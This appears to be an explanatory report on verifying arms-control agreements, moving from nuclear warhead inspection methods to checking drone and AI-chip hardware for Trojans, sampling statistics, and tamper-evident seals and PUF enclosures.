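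On March 1, Soviet officials refused to let a loaded railcar go through the CargoScan scanner. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, the railcar stood under American observation until the evening of March 9, when the plant moved it out. The Soviet side opened its canister at the inspectors' request, but two more missiles left that day without a scan. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described this as probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the agreed rules. The scanner was in use by the end of March.

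Inspectors used a simpler instrument at former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so they emitted different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each kind in the summer of 1989, and how later teams compared their own readings with them. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Three similar warheads should emit about three times as many neutrons as one, so even this wide tolerance could distinguish the two missiles. Inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, regardless of the readings.

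The equipment worked because the difference between a banned and a permitted missile was large and physical, and because the inspectors could fall back on opening a canister. A state can still accept a measurement in principle and spend almost two years arguing about the machine, as happened with CargoScan. Equipment for later inspections still needed formal approval. Sandia Lab News reports that Russian specialists spent 30 days examining new American equipment for New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026.

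### The British-Norwegian information barrier

Confirming that a container holds a warhead component is harder, and in 2007 Britain and Norway began jointly designing an information barrier for this task. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe two prototypes, one built in each country to the joint design, with a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit. Because the only output was a colored light, they considered joint design essential to both sides' confidence in the device. They also made the unit modular. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the removed one. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the data processor. That exception protected the host, but a cheating host would also gain most from altering the data processor.

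The prototypes had their first field test in June 2009, in a mock dismantlement of a nuclear bomb. The two countries exchanged roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon's core. Both prototypes worked. But the host supplied all the equipment inside the secure area, its staff took the measurements, and the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment during the exercise. The test therefore showed that the barrier could recognize cobalt-60 in the field, but not that inspectors could catch a host that had rigged the unit.

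A later version confirmed that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The team tested it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized plutonium standards. They also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor carries out, to find out which was easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) stresses that the barrier remained a research tool and that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection.

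In a December 2010 exercise, the host would not discuss how it built its containers, for security reasons. The inspectors could not tell whether the host might fool a detector placed outside one, so they never worked out a suitable inspection plan. Better electronics would not remove this difficulty, because an inspector who does not know what surrounds a detector can doubt a passing result even if the detector works perfectly.

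### Electronics simple enough to check

The British-Norwegian unit used a small 8-bit processor, which was modest for the field. One American barrier ran Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser's earlier prototype ran Linux on an 866-megahertz chip. A host could hide a great deal in such systems, so Kütt and Glaser built their second prototype with an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors.

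They give two reasons to trust the chip. It runs at one megahertz, which leaves little capacity for a hidden program, and nobody in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection system that had not yet been designed. The chip is also unusually well documented. Enthusiasts have photographed its circuits, reconstructed the complete schematic and built a working copy out of separate transistors.

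The prototype counts 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them into twelve broad energy bins. It then compares each bin *M* with the corresponding template bin *T* by adding up

(*M* − *T*)² / *T*

over all twelve. The division by *T* allows for the random variation in radioactive decay. If the template bin holds 10,000 counts, a reading of 10,100 adds 1 to the total, which is what chance alone would typically produce, whereas a reading of 10,500 adds 25. A matching object should therefore score around a dozen. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100, an arbitrary value that treaty partners would have to negotiate. They made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a weak cesium-137 source added, and the scores separated the two clearly. The whole program took up about 4,000 bytes, so a person could read all of it.

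The tests used small laboratory sources, and a host trying to imitate a warhead could use a more convincing method than adding cesium. Besides the processor, the system needed a commercial high-voltage module and a separate chip to digitize the detector's signal, and B would want to authenticate both. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so its age is a weaker reason to trust it unless the inspectors can confirm when a particular chip was made. Kütt and Glaser left the problem of dating chips for future work.

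Kowitt, Moore and colleagues have since removed the processor altogether. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), they built a measuring circuit from about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, none of them programmable. A neutron beam passes through the object, whose isotopes absorb neutrons of particular energies. Faster neutrons arrive earlier, so the arrival time indicates the energy. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within either of two agreed time windows and discards the rest before anything can record them. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal, which could be sensitive. Even the two counts might reveal sensitive information, so the host also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam.

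In tests with metal plates, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Inspectors could X-ray the parts or break a few open. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component in the factory or during shipping. They also did not address how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the cables, so B can easily check only the middle of a longer chain of equipment.

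### Comparing two objects without recording either

An information barrier collects secrets and then has to keep them from leaking. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a way to avoid collecting them. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which show someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

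The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. When a neutron strikes a droplet hard enough, the droplet turns into a lasting, visible bubble, so the bubbles can be counted without any electronics. With nothing in the way, the agreed neutron exposure produces about 1,200 bubbles in a tube. Suppose only 400 would form behind a certain part of a genuine warhead. Before the inspection, and out of the inspectors' sight, the host exposes the tube for that position to neutrons until it holds 800 bubbles. A genuine warhead then adds 400, for a total of 1,200. The host does the same for every position, so if the warhead is genuine, the inspectors find about 1,200 bubbles in every tube, which they could have predicted without seeing a warhead.

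The random variation must not reveal the secret either. The host prepares the tubes with neutrons too, so the 800 bubbles it puts in also vary at random. The total therefore varies by about 35, just as it would with no object in the beam. If the host could put in exactly 800 bubbles every time, the total would vary only as much as the warhead's 400 do, typically by about 20, and inspectors who noticed this smaller spread over many tests could work out the 400.

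A cheating host would prepare the tubes to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which set of tubes goes with which object, including the reference warhead. If the host presents ten objects and one is a fake with its own matching tubes, the fake gets those tubes one time in ten. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which might escape notice in, say, 10 percent of tests. The host's overall chance of success is then

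0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A second round with newly prepared tubes and a new random assignment would reduce it to about 4 percent. Cheating also risks exposing the host's secrets, because a mismatch produces a pattern that contains information about the objects.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on an arrangement of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes, using seven tubes and ten exposures for each case. When the object matched the reference, the probability that chance alone would produce deviations at least as large as those measured was 47 percent. The test clearly detected three altered arrangements, in which they reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one. In a fourth, they replaced a steel cube with an aluminum one, and the probability was about 1.3 percent. These results suggest using a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes of this size. The experiment demonstrated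 the principle, but it used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it did not establish how well the method would detect a carefully made fake warhead.

### Using some units and dismantling the others

Even with a simple approved design, B needs to know that the unit used in the inspection follows it. Dismantling that unit before the inspection would make it unusable, and A may refuse to hand it over afterwards. The parties can avoid this problem by choosing the unit at random. A delivers ten units that it says are identical, a draw picks one for the inspection, and B takes the other nine home and dismantles them. A keeps the inspected unit and can give up the other nine without revealing secrets, because they have never been near a secret object.

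If A rigs one of the ten units, there is a 10 percent chance that the draw picks it for use. Otherwise, B's engineers get to open it. If A rigs two or more, they get at least one. With 100 units instead of ten, A's best chance of avoiding detection falls to 1 percent, provided that B's engineers recognize a rigged unit when they open it. Philippe and colleagues include a similar step, in which inspectors choose some of the bubble detectors for use and may take the rest home to check their calibration.

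A and B should draw the unit jointly. If B drew it alone, A might suspect that B had tampered with one unit in transit and made sure to pick it. A and B can each choose a secret number and exchange cryptographic commitments to the numbers before revealing them. They then add the two numbers, and the last digit of the sum identifies the unit. If either side chose its number at random, the other cannot steer the result.

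The odds are much worse for a fleet, where most of the units go into service. Suppose A has 1,000 gateways, 10 of which it has altered, and B may pick 50 at random and dismantle them. The first pick is an honest unit with probability 990/1000. If it is, 989 honest units remain among 999, and so on up to the fiftieth pick. The probability that B finds nothing is therefore

(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × (941/951) ≈ 0.60,

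and B detects the cheating with a probability of about 40 percent. In general, with *N* units, *K* of them altered, and a sample of *n*, the probability of finding nothing is

C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The formula divides the number of samples that contain only honest units by the number of all possible samples.

| Altered units among 1,000 | Chance of detection with 50 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
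|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99% | 29 |
| 10 | about 40% | 258 |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |

If only one unit is altered, B's chance of finding it equals the fraction of the fleet that B examines, so a 95 percent chance requires examining 950 units. If the examination destroys them, A is left with 50 gateways. These figures hold only if B always recognizes an altered unit. If B's engineers miss the alteration half the time, examining 258 units gives about a 75 percent chance of catching at least one of ten altered units, instead of 95 percent. If only one unit is altered, examining 950 gives less than a 50 percent chance of catching it.

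Whether random inspection is enough depends on what one altered unit can do. Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think it significantly constrains a cheat who has to modify a broad array of hardware, but offers no defense where a single modified piece is enough. Their example is one device that lets an outsider into a secured group of AI chips, where large amounts of unencrypted data are exposed. In the agreement between A and B, one drone with a forbidden wire could carry out one forbidden attack, while one altered gateway could pass a computer's firing orders to every drone that connects through it. Sampling may therefore be adequate for the drones, but B would want to check every gateway.

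### Instruments for programmable hardware

Nuclear inspectors deal with objects whose important properties stay the same. Nobody can remove the plutonium from a warhead without opening it, so a green light remains valid as long as the container stays closed. But if A loads a new AI model into a drone, only the electrical state of its memory changes. The drone's weight, wiring and neutron image stay the same. A physical comparison can therefore support the match claim for the hardware, but it can't show what the drone will do after the next software update.

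Comparing circuit boards in this way would also require much finer detail. Philippe and colleagues swapped cubes five centimeters wide and got a borderline result for one swap, whereas an extra connection on a circuit board can be thinner than a hair. They suggest that physical zero-knowledge proofs could have other uses, such as forensic DNA analysis, but they did not try to compare electronics.

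A simple chip like the 6502 could also run equipment that does a small, fixed job. The standard release module would be a good candidate, since A and B could both examine it freely and choose units by a joint draw. But a 6502 could not replace the drone's AI processor. A small vision model may need 20 billion arithmetic operations per image, which would take a one-megahertz chip more than five hours even at one operation per cycle. The chip also could not monitor a fast network connection, because a gigabit link delivers 125 bytes in each of the chip's clock cycles. On a slow link that carried only release orders, at perhaps 100 bytes a second, it would have 10,000 cycles per byte, which might be enough to count the orders and check their format.

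The 6502's age makes it easier to trust, because its designers could not have known that it might one day be used to measure a warhead. The same argument counts against modern AI chips. Governments already discuss using them to enforce agreements and export rules, as China's complaint about the H20 showed, so an intelligence service that wanted to plant a weakness in future inspection equipment would know to target them.

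Joint development, which American and Soviet teams used for nuclear verification, has a better chance of working for AI. Harack and colleagues think that rivals would have to develop some parts of an AI verification system either together or in public, with cash prizes for anyone who finds a flaw. Public scrutiny suits software and simple circuits. The researchers expect strong resistance to joint supervision of the design and manufacture of the most advanced chips, because this would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the governments involved would see that as a security risk.

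One proposal is to leave the complicated chip untrusted and surround it with simpler hardware that both sides have checked. Both sides have some hope of understanding the simpler hardware, but it has to catch every path by which the chip could break the agreement. Random selection is a poor substitute when the complicated chip itself has to be trusted. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so B could dismantle dozens from a fair draw and still not know whether the one in A's drone was the same.

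## Checking that a chip or circuit board matches its design

B may be unable to prove that two advanced chips are identical, but it can compare a board or a chip with its drawings. How much B learns depends on the size of the change it is looking for. A wire on a circuit board is typically about a tenth of a millimeter wide, so an inspector can follow it with a magnifying glass. A logic cell, the small group of transistors that carries out one simple operation, can be less than a thousandth of a millimeter tall. The methods that show such small features are slow, and the most practical one destroys the chip.

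### Boards and X-rays

B's inspectors would start with A's board drawings and parts list. They would photograph both sides of the board, check that every part is where the drawings put it, and use X-rays to follow the wires in the board's inner layers and underneath the chips. These steps are most of what B needs to find out whether a wire connects the AI processor to the release circuit. The inspection leaves the board intact, so B can repeat it for every drone instead of relying on a sample.

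The comparison reveals little about what is inside each part. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023) describes using acid to open a set of microSD memory cards after a batch of products failed. The cards all carried the same brand and capacity, but their internal construction varied widely, and he suspected that some came from unauthorized production runs. Ordinary X-rays would have helped only a little. They show the size of the silicon inside a package and the position of the thin wires attached to it, but not the pattern of transistors, because silicon is nearly transparent to them. With X-rays, B might notice an extra chip inside a package, but not a different circuit on a chip of the same size.

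### Infrared light through the back of a chip

Huang's own method, IRIS, works because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometers, and ordinary camera sensors can still detect some of this light. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit the exposed back of a chip with infrared lamps and photographed the reflections from the lowest layer of wiring. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than with visible light, so an exposure takes several seconds. An earlier team had made similar images with a laser instrument that cost roughly a million dollars.

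The sharpest images resolve about 1,000 nanometers. A logic cell on a 28-nanometer chip is about 800 nanometers tall, so it appears as roughly one pixel. (A name like "28-nanometer" identifies a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips.) Larger structures are easy to identify, so an inspector can count the memory blocks and the circuits that drive the chip's outside connections. Huang expects to be able to estimate the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on the newest chips. That would help B check a capacity limit, at least for the memory built into the processor.

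To catch smaller changes, Huang proposes combining the infrared images with a self-test built into the chip, which would compute a check value from the chip's normal operation. A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuits, would need extra circuitry to fake the right value. Designers could make the test more demanding until that circuitry was large enough to see in infrared. Huang roughly estimates that a 28-nanometer chip would need only a few extra bits in the test. His published images show ordinary commercial chips and do not include a Trojan caught by this method.

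IRIS works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many packages in mobile devices do. Its main advantage is that it works after assembly, so B photographs the same chip that the device will use.

### Four generations under the electron microscope

A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors, but only on a surface, so the laboratory first has to remove the material that covers them. X-ray ptychography can show the transistors without removing that material, but it needs a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building, and few exist. Published ptychography scans have covered only small regions of a chip. Huang adds that the chip has to travel to the synchrotron and back, which gives a courier the chance to swap it.

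In the best-known test of the electron microscope, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023) set an attacking team against a defending team. Moos had designed four chips for his doctorate, each of a different generation, and still had the design files. He couldn't alter the finished chips, so he altered the files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). In each file, he replaced a working cell with empty filler at four random places and with a different cell at six others. To the defenders, each chip therefore appeared to contain four added and six replaced cells, for a total of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells across the four chips.

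The defenders did not know what to look for or where. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back, took several thousand images and combined them into one large image. Then they aligned it with the design file and cropped out an image of each cell. To find added cells, their software searched the filler areas for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the same type. The last column of the table gives results from a later analysis of the same images.

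| Generation | Cells on the chip | Imaging time | Added cells found (false alarms) | Replaced cells found, 2023 (false alarms) | Replaced cells found, 2026 (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (136) | 6 of 6 (30) |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (6) | 6 of 6 (over 5,000) |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 (4) | 6 of 6 (11) | 6 of 6 (16) |
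| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 (17) | 3 of 6 (343) | 6 of 6 (91) |

In their 2023 study, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the newest chip. False alarms were rare compared with the number of cells, and debris or dust caused some of them. It affected 161 cells across the four chips, and on the 28-nanometer chip a single hair could hide a whole row. The team expected a better microscope and better software to improve the results.

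### Cells that look the same

The later analysis partly supports them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise and then compared the positions of the vias. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. On the 65-nanometer chip, however, their software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias, producing thousands of false alarms. They recommend using both methods together.

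But the attackers in 2023 had chosen their replacements at random, and a state would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues therefore searched each factory's cell library, the standard set of cells from which designers build a chip, for cells of the same width that look alike but do different jobs. The 28-nanometer library contained five pairs with identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometer libraries contained one each, and the closest pair in the 65-nanometer library was nearly identical. In most of the look-alike pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0.

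A few such swaps can be enough to compromise a processor. In a simulated processor design, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in the 28-nanometer version and three in the 65-nanometer version. The altered processor treated every program as if it had the highest level of access, including access to secret keys. They did not manufacture it, but they judge that an inspector with images like those from 2023 could not see the change. A sharper microscope wouldn't help much, because the swapped cells look the same at this level of detail.

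Designers can counter this attack by avoiding every cell that has a look-alike, because any swap would then introduce a cell with a visibly different pattern. For the 28-nanometer design, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the area by 0.013 percent and the power consumption by 0.022 percent, too little to matter in a battery-powered device.

The remedy assumes an attacker who can only swap one library cell for another, for example by tampering with the design file on its way to the factory. Dorschel and colleagues write that no defense is practical against an attacker with essentially unrestricted control, which A may have if it owns the factory. A factory could change how a transistor behaves by altering the impurities in the silicon, without changing any visible shape. Huang considers such changes invisible to infrared, electron microscopes and synchrotrons. Dorschel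 and colleagues are slightly more hopeful because special electron-microscope techniques can reveal the impurities, but they expect uniform images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain.

### Why an AI processor is harder to check

The test chips were small, and the examined part of the 28-nanometer chip covered only 0.96 square millimeters. If the AI processor in A's drone were of the same generation and measured 100 square millimeters, one microscope working at the same speed would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, to photograph it. The 2023 method would wrongly flag about 36,000 cells as replaced, and the 2026 method about 9,500. At one minute per cell, an analyst would need four working weeks to check even the 9,500.

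A state could afford this for an important chip and could buy more microscopes. But current AI processors have billions of transistors and much smaller features, so checking them requires more images at higher magnification. Dorschel and colleagues also found that cells looked more alike on the 28-nanometer chip than on the older three. They expect the trend to continue, though they examined only one library per generation.

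The images also show only the bottom layer of the chip, where the cells are. Modern processors have ten or more layers of wiring above it, and an attacker could leave all the cells in place but connect them differently. To check the wiring, a laboratory has to expose and photograph each layer, and software has to trace the outlines of the wires instead of comparing patterns of dots. Researchers are still working on reliable ways to do this.

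B also needs a design to compare the images with, but chip companies keep their layouts secret and license parts of their designs from other companies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes an industry expert who sees little transparency about the security of these licensed blocks. Without the design file, B can only compare one chip with another, which would miss a function hidden in all of them. Even with the file, B would miss a function added before the file was finished. Both microscope studies assume that nobody has done this, but *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, associates hardware Trojans with the early stages of design as well as with manufacturing.

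Even if every chip that B destroys matches its design, the untested one in the drone may not. B could reduce this risk by taking infrared photographs of both chips before destroying one. B would then notice a substitute with a different layout, but not a few swapped cells.

The most recent survey of the subject, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), examines attacks and countermeasures from design through manufacturing and similarly concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that include malicious licensed blocks, altered impurities and the substitution of one piece of silicon for another inside a package, and notes that none of these can be repaired with an update once the chip is in use.

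Ilhan and colleagues recommend several overlapping checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing factory data without exposing trade secrets. In A's drone, the strictest checks would apply to the release controller and any chip that holds a signing key. This is a sensible use of limited effort, but it still leaves B without strong evidence about the AI processor. The remaining options are to build the processor differently or to stop relying on it.

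### Older and simpler chips

A and B could agree to use only chips from a generation that a microscope can check. The price is power and size. As a rough rule, the energy for one operation is proportional to the feature size *L* times the square of the supply voltage *V*. With typical voltages of 1.2 volts at 90 nanometers and 0.9 volts at 28, an operation on the older chip therefore takes

(90 / 28) × (1.2 / 0.9)² ≈ 5.7

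times as much energy. Suppose that a specialized 28-nanometer AI chip performs a trillion operations per joule. The table estimates the power for two workloads. One is the small vision model described earlier, which needs 0.6 trillion operations a second. The other is the full 67 trillion a second of the Jetson Orin module in Russia's MS001 drone.

| Generation | Cells per square millimeter on the test chips | Power for the small vision model | Power for 67 trillion operations a second |
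|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.22 million | 3.4 watts | 380 watts |
| 65 nm | 0.31 million | 2.5 watts | 280 watts |
| 40 nm | 0.87 million | 1.3 watts | 140 watts |
| 28 nm | 1.53 million | 0.6 watts | 67 watts |

For a quadcopter whose motors draw 150 watts and which can fly for half an hour, running the vision model on a 90-nanometer chip instead of a 28-nanometer one would shorten the flight by about half a minute. Running the full workload at 90 nanometers would draw more than twice as much power as the motors. Old chips are therefore realistic for a drone that only has to recognize trucks, but not for one that uses all the computing power of a current module. For the vision model, 40 nanometers looks like the best compromise. Both teams found every change at that size with few false alarms, and the chip needs less than a watt more than its 28-nanometer equivalent.

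For larger models, the limit is memory. Memory chips from the 90-nanometer era typically held a gigabit or less, so a device with 2 gigabytes would need at least sixteen of them, and B would have to check those too.

The release controller could use an old chip with almost no drawback, because it probably needs only tens of thousands of cells and a few thousandths of a watt. B's laboratory could photograph such a chip in hours and examine many samples.

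### Open designs and shared factories

A published design gives B a file to compare with the images and lets B's engineers search the logic for hidden functions, which they can't do with a microscope. Publishing a design doesn't make the chip slower, but A gives up whatever performance separates the best open design from the best secret one, and may consider that gap too wide for a weapon. A also has to accept that B will know exactly how much computing power the chip provides.

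At least one AI chip design, Nvidia's NVDLA, is already open. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) uses it to study whether language models can help engineers look for security flaws. The study deliberately covers only one module, the point where configuration requests enter the chip. It lists as open questions how to automate a complete check and how simulation and mathematical proof can correct the errors that language models introduce. So B could read all of NVDLA and still be far from establishing that it contains nothing harmful. The cell library would also usually stay secret, unless A and B persuaded the factory to disclose it.

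Even when a design is open, the manufactured chip may not match it. A and B could address this by making the chips together. Each side would keep a hash of the approved design file, watch technicians prepare the masks that print the circuit onto silicon, follow the wafers through the factory, and examine randomly chosen finished chips under a microscope. These steps use familiar techniques, but joint fabrication of chips for rival militaries remains a proposal.

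Joint fabrication would probably increase the drone's power use, but only because the chips would likely be made in an older factory, which would bring the penalties in the table above. Governments and companies are likely to keep rivals away from the most advanced production lines, for the reasons that made Harack and colleagues expect resistance to joint supervision.

Guards at the factory gate would not be enough either. Dorschel and colleagues note that a single person with access to the design files could swap cells without the rest of the factory noticing. In Semiconductor Engineering, the security researcher Matthew Hicks says of chips made on US soil, "There are spies, and there are ways to leverage people." The two sides would have to watch the machines, protect the design files, and record every change to those files.

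### Leaving the AI processor untrusted

Leaving the AI processor untrusted reduces the drone's performance least, because A keeps the newest chip, which is fast and uses little power. B examines only the simpler hardware around it, such as the release module. For the gateway, Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. In other equipment, an enclosure could guard the complex chip.

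*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an intermediate arrangement for AI chips, in which a separate "guarantee processor" on the device would produce verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. B could learn more from this than from a release module. But the guarantee processor has to observe a fast and complicated chip closely enough to support those claims, so it would be more complicated to inspect than a switch controller. The technology is still only a proposal.

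Whether B can leave the AI processor untrusted depends on what A has promised. If A has promised that the AI cannot fire the weapon, B can check the connections around the processor without knowing what the processor computes. A promise that the drone runs only one approved model is about the computation itself. If the evidence for that promise comes from the processor, B is relying on the component it is least able to inspect.

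## Detecting alteration after inspection

B can use a microscope to confirm that A's release module matches its design on the day of the inspection. The drone then returns to A's workshop, where technicians have the tools, privacy and time to alter the module. To keep relying on the inspection, B needs to be able to tell whether anyone has opened the module since.

Engineers have worked on detecting tampering for decades, mostly to protect owners from thieves. A bank, for example, is happy for its cash machine to erase its own secrets if someone breaks in. In the agreement between A and B, however, A owns the drones and is also the party suspected of tampering. A can practice on spare drones until its technicians leave no trace. If they ruin a module in the process, A can blame a hard landing and ask for a new inspection.

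### Slowing, revealing and reacting

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) separates several kinds of protection. Tamper resistance makes access slower and more expensive, for example by burying a circuit board in hard resin. Tamper evidence leaves a trace that an honest inspector can find later. Tamper detection uses sensors to pick up an intrusion as it happens and usually triggers a response, such as erasing the device's keys.

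B mainly needs evidence of whether A has broken the agreement, not a way to disable A's drones. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) similarly think that, for AI chips in data centers, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what has happened. In their view, an enclosure that responds to tampering becomes necessary when the owner also has to guarantee future behavior. Tamper-evident enclosures could also be simpler, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

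The strongest commercial products respond to tampering. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the top rating, Level 4, under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. IBM and Private Machines made them. IBM's card sits inside a mesh of fine conductors, and its circuits erase the secrets if the mesh breaks. Nobody has publicly broken the current products, though an older IBM model was broken. The manufacturers publish little about how the defenses work, so B would have to trust a design it cannot examine.

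Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because it limits how many devices A could alter. If defeating each enclosure takes A's best laboratory a month, A could still alter one gateway, but not a thousand drones.

### Seals and glitter

Seals are the cheapest evidence of whether a device was altered after inspection. bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, which concerns a handheld device for protecting secrets, gives the "warranty void if removed" sticker over a screw as a very basic example. A state can print another sticker, and according to Greenwald, the NSA put factory seals back on the routers it had opened. Petrie and Aarne add that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated too. A useful seal therefore needs a feature that A can see but cannot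 reproduce.

To detect tampering between visits, B's inspectors could cover the module's screws and seams with clear resin full of glitter. As the resin hardens, the flakes settle at random positions and angles, so each one shines only when light strikes it from a particular direction. The inspectors photograph the resin under several lamps, then repeat the photographs at the next visit and compare the two sets. To hide an intrusion, A would have to put hundreds of flakes back at the right angles. The pictures reveal nothing about the weapon, so both sides can keep copies.

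Photographs can also identify the drone itself. Casting marks and the weave of a carbon-fiber frame differ slightly between units, so B would notice if A presented the same compliant drone under two serial numbers.

But glitter reveals tampering only when someone inspects it, and only on the surface it covers, so A might cut through an unsealed wall instead. Sand and sunlight also wear down the resin on a drone in the field, so B has to accept some missing flakes, which could let an imperfect repair by A pass inspection.

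*Glitter PUF* (Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues) proposes turning images of glitter reflections into a physical unclonable function (PUF). A PUF is a hardware feature whose random manufacturing variation yields an identity or key that is hard to copy.

### A key that disappears with the enclosure

A PUF can also cover a whole device. In 2018 Vincent Immler and colleagues in Germany presented B-TREPID, an envelope that wraps around a casing with a circuit board inside. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) gives its dimensions as 18.5 by 9 centimeters, roughly enough for a small controller. The envelope has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, separated by plastic film. Each pair of electrodes, one from each layer, has a capacitance (ability to store charge) that depends on tiny irregularities in the copper and the film, and the 256 pairs provide many values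 to measure.

To use this kind of envelope on the release module, A and B would first enroll it together. B checks the module, both sides wrap it, and a circuit inside measures the capacitances and turns them into a secret. The circuit derives two keys from the secret: a private signing key, which stays inside, and a public key, which B takes home. At every later start, the circuit measures the envelope again and derives the same private key. The module contains no key when the power is off, so it doesn't need a battery to protect one.

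Drilling through the envelope changes the capacitances, so the circuit derives the wrong key. If A wrapped the module in a new envelope, its different irregularities would lead to signatures that fail verification against B's stored public key.

The developers of B-TREPID drilled into it with a 0.3-millimeter drill and reported that the protected data became unreadable. They had working prototypes but had not yet developed series production. *The Wiretap Channel* reports measurements of 50 of these envelopes and 115 flat covers, which protect only the top or bottom of a board. The capacitances of both followed a bell-shaped distribution and reacted to outside influences in the same way. None of these results comes from a drone.

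Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key from a PUF enclosure may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running device. While the device runs, the key also passes through circuits where a laboratory might read it, so they suggest placing those circuits where nobody can reach them without destroying the PUF. Another common defense encrypts the device's software with the key, so that a damaged device no longer works. This would do little to stop A, which wrote the software and can load it again, so B's evidence has to come from the signature.

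### Correcting errors without correcting damage

Two measurements of the same object never agree exactly, but a key with one wrong bit is useless. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) compiles figures for PUFs inside chips. In one design, based on memory errors at low voltage, up to 6 percent of the bits changed between readings of the same chip, while 49 percent differed between two chips. That makes it easy to tell the chips apart. But at a 6 percent error rate, the chance of reading 256 bits without a mistake is

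0.94^256 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−7,

or about one in 7.6 million. The device therefore has to correct errors before it uses the key.

A simple method spreads each secret bit over several measured bits. For example, suppose the secret bit is 1, which the device writes as 11111, and the envelope's measured bits are 10110. The device stores a string with a 1 wherever these two differ, 01001. At the next start, noise flips the third measured bit, so the reading is 10010. The device compares this reading with the stored string in the same way and gets 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the device recovers the secret bit as 1. Someone who reads only the stored string learns nothing about the secret bit if the measured bits are random.

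Five measured bits per secret bit would still be too few. At a 6 percent error rate, the device would derive the wrong 256-bit key at about 40 percent of starts. Using 15 measured bits per secret bit reduces this failure rate to about one start in 50,000, but the device then needs 3,840 bits from its PUF.

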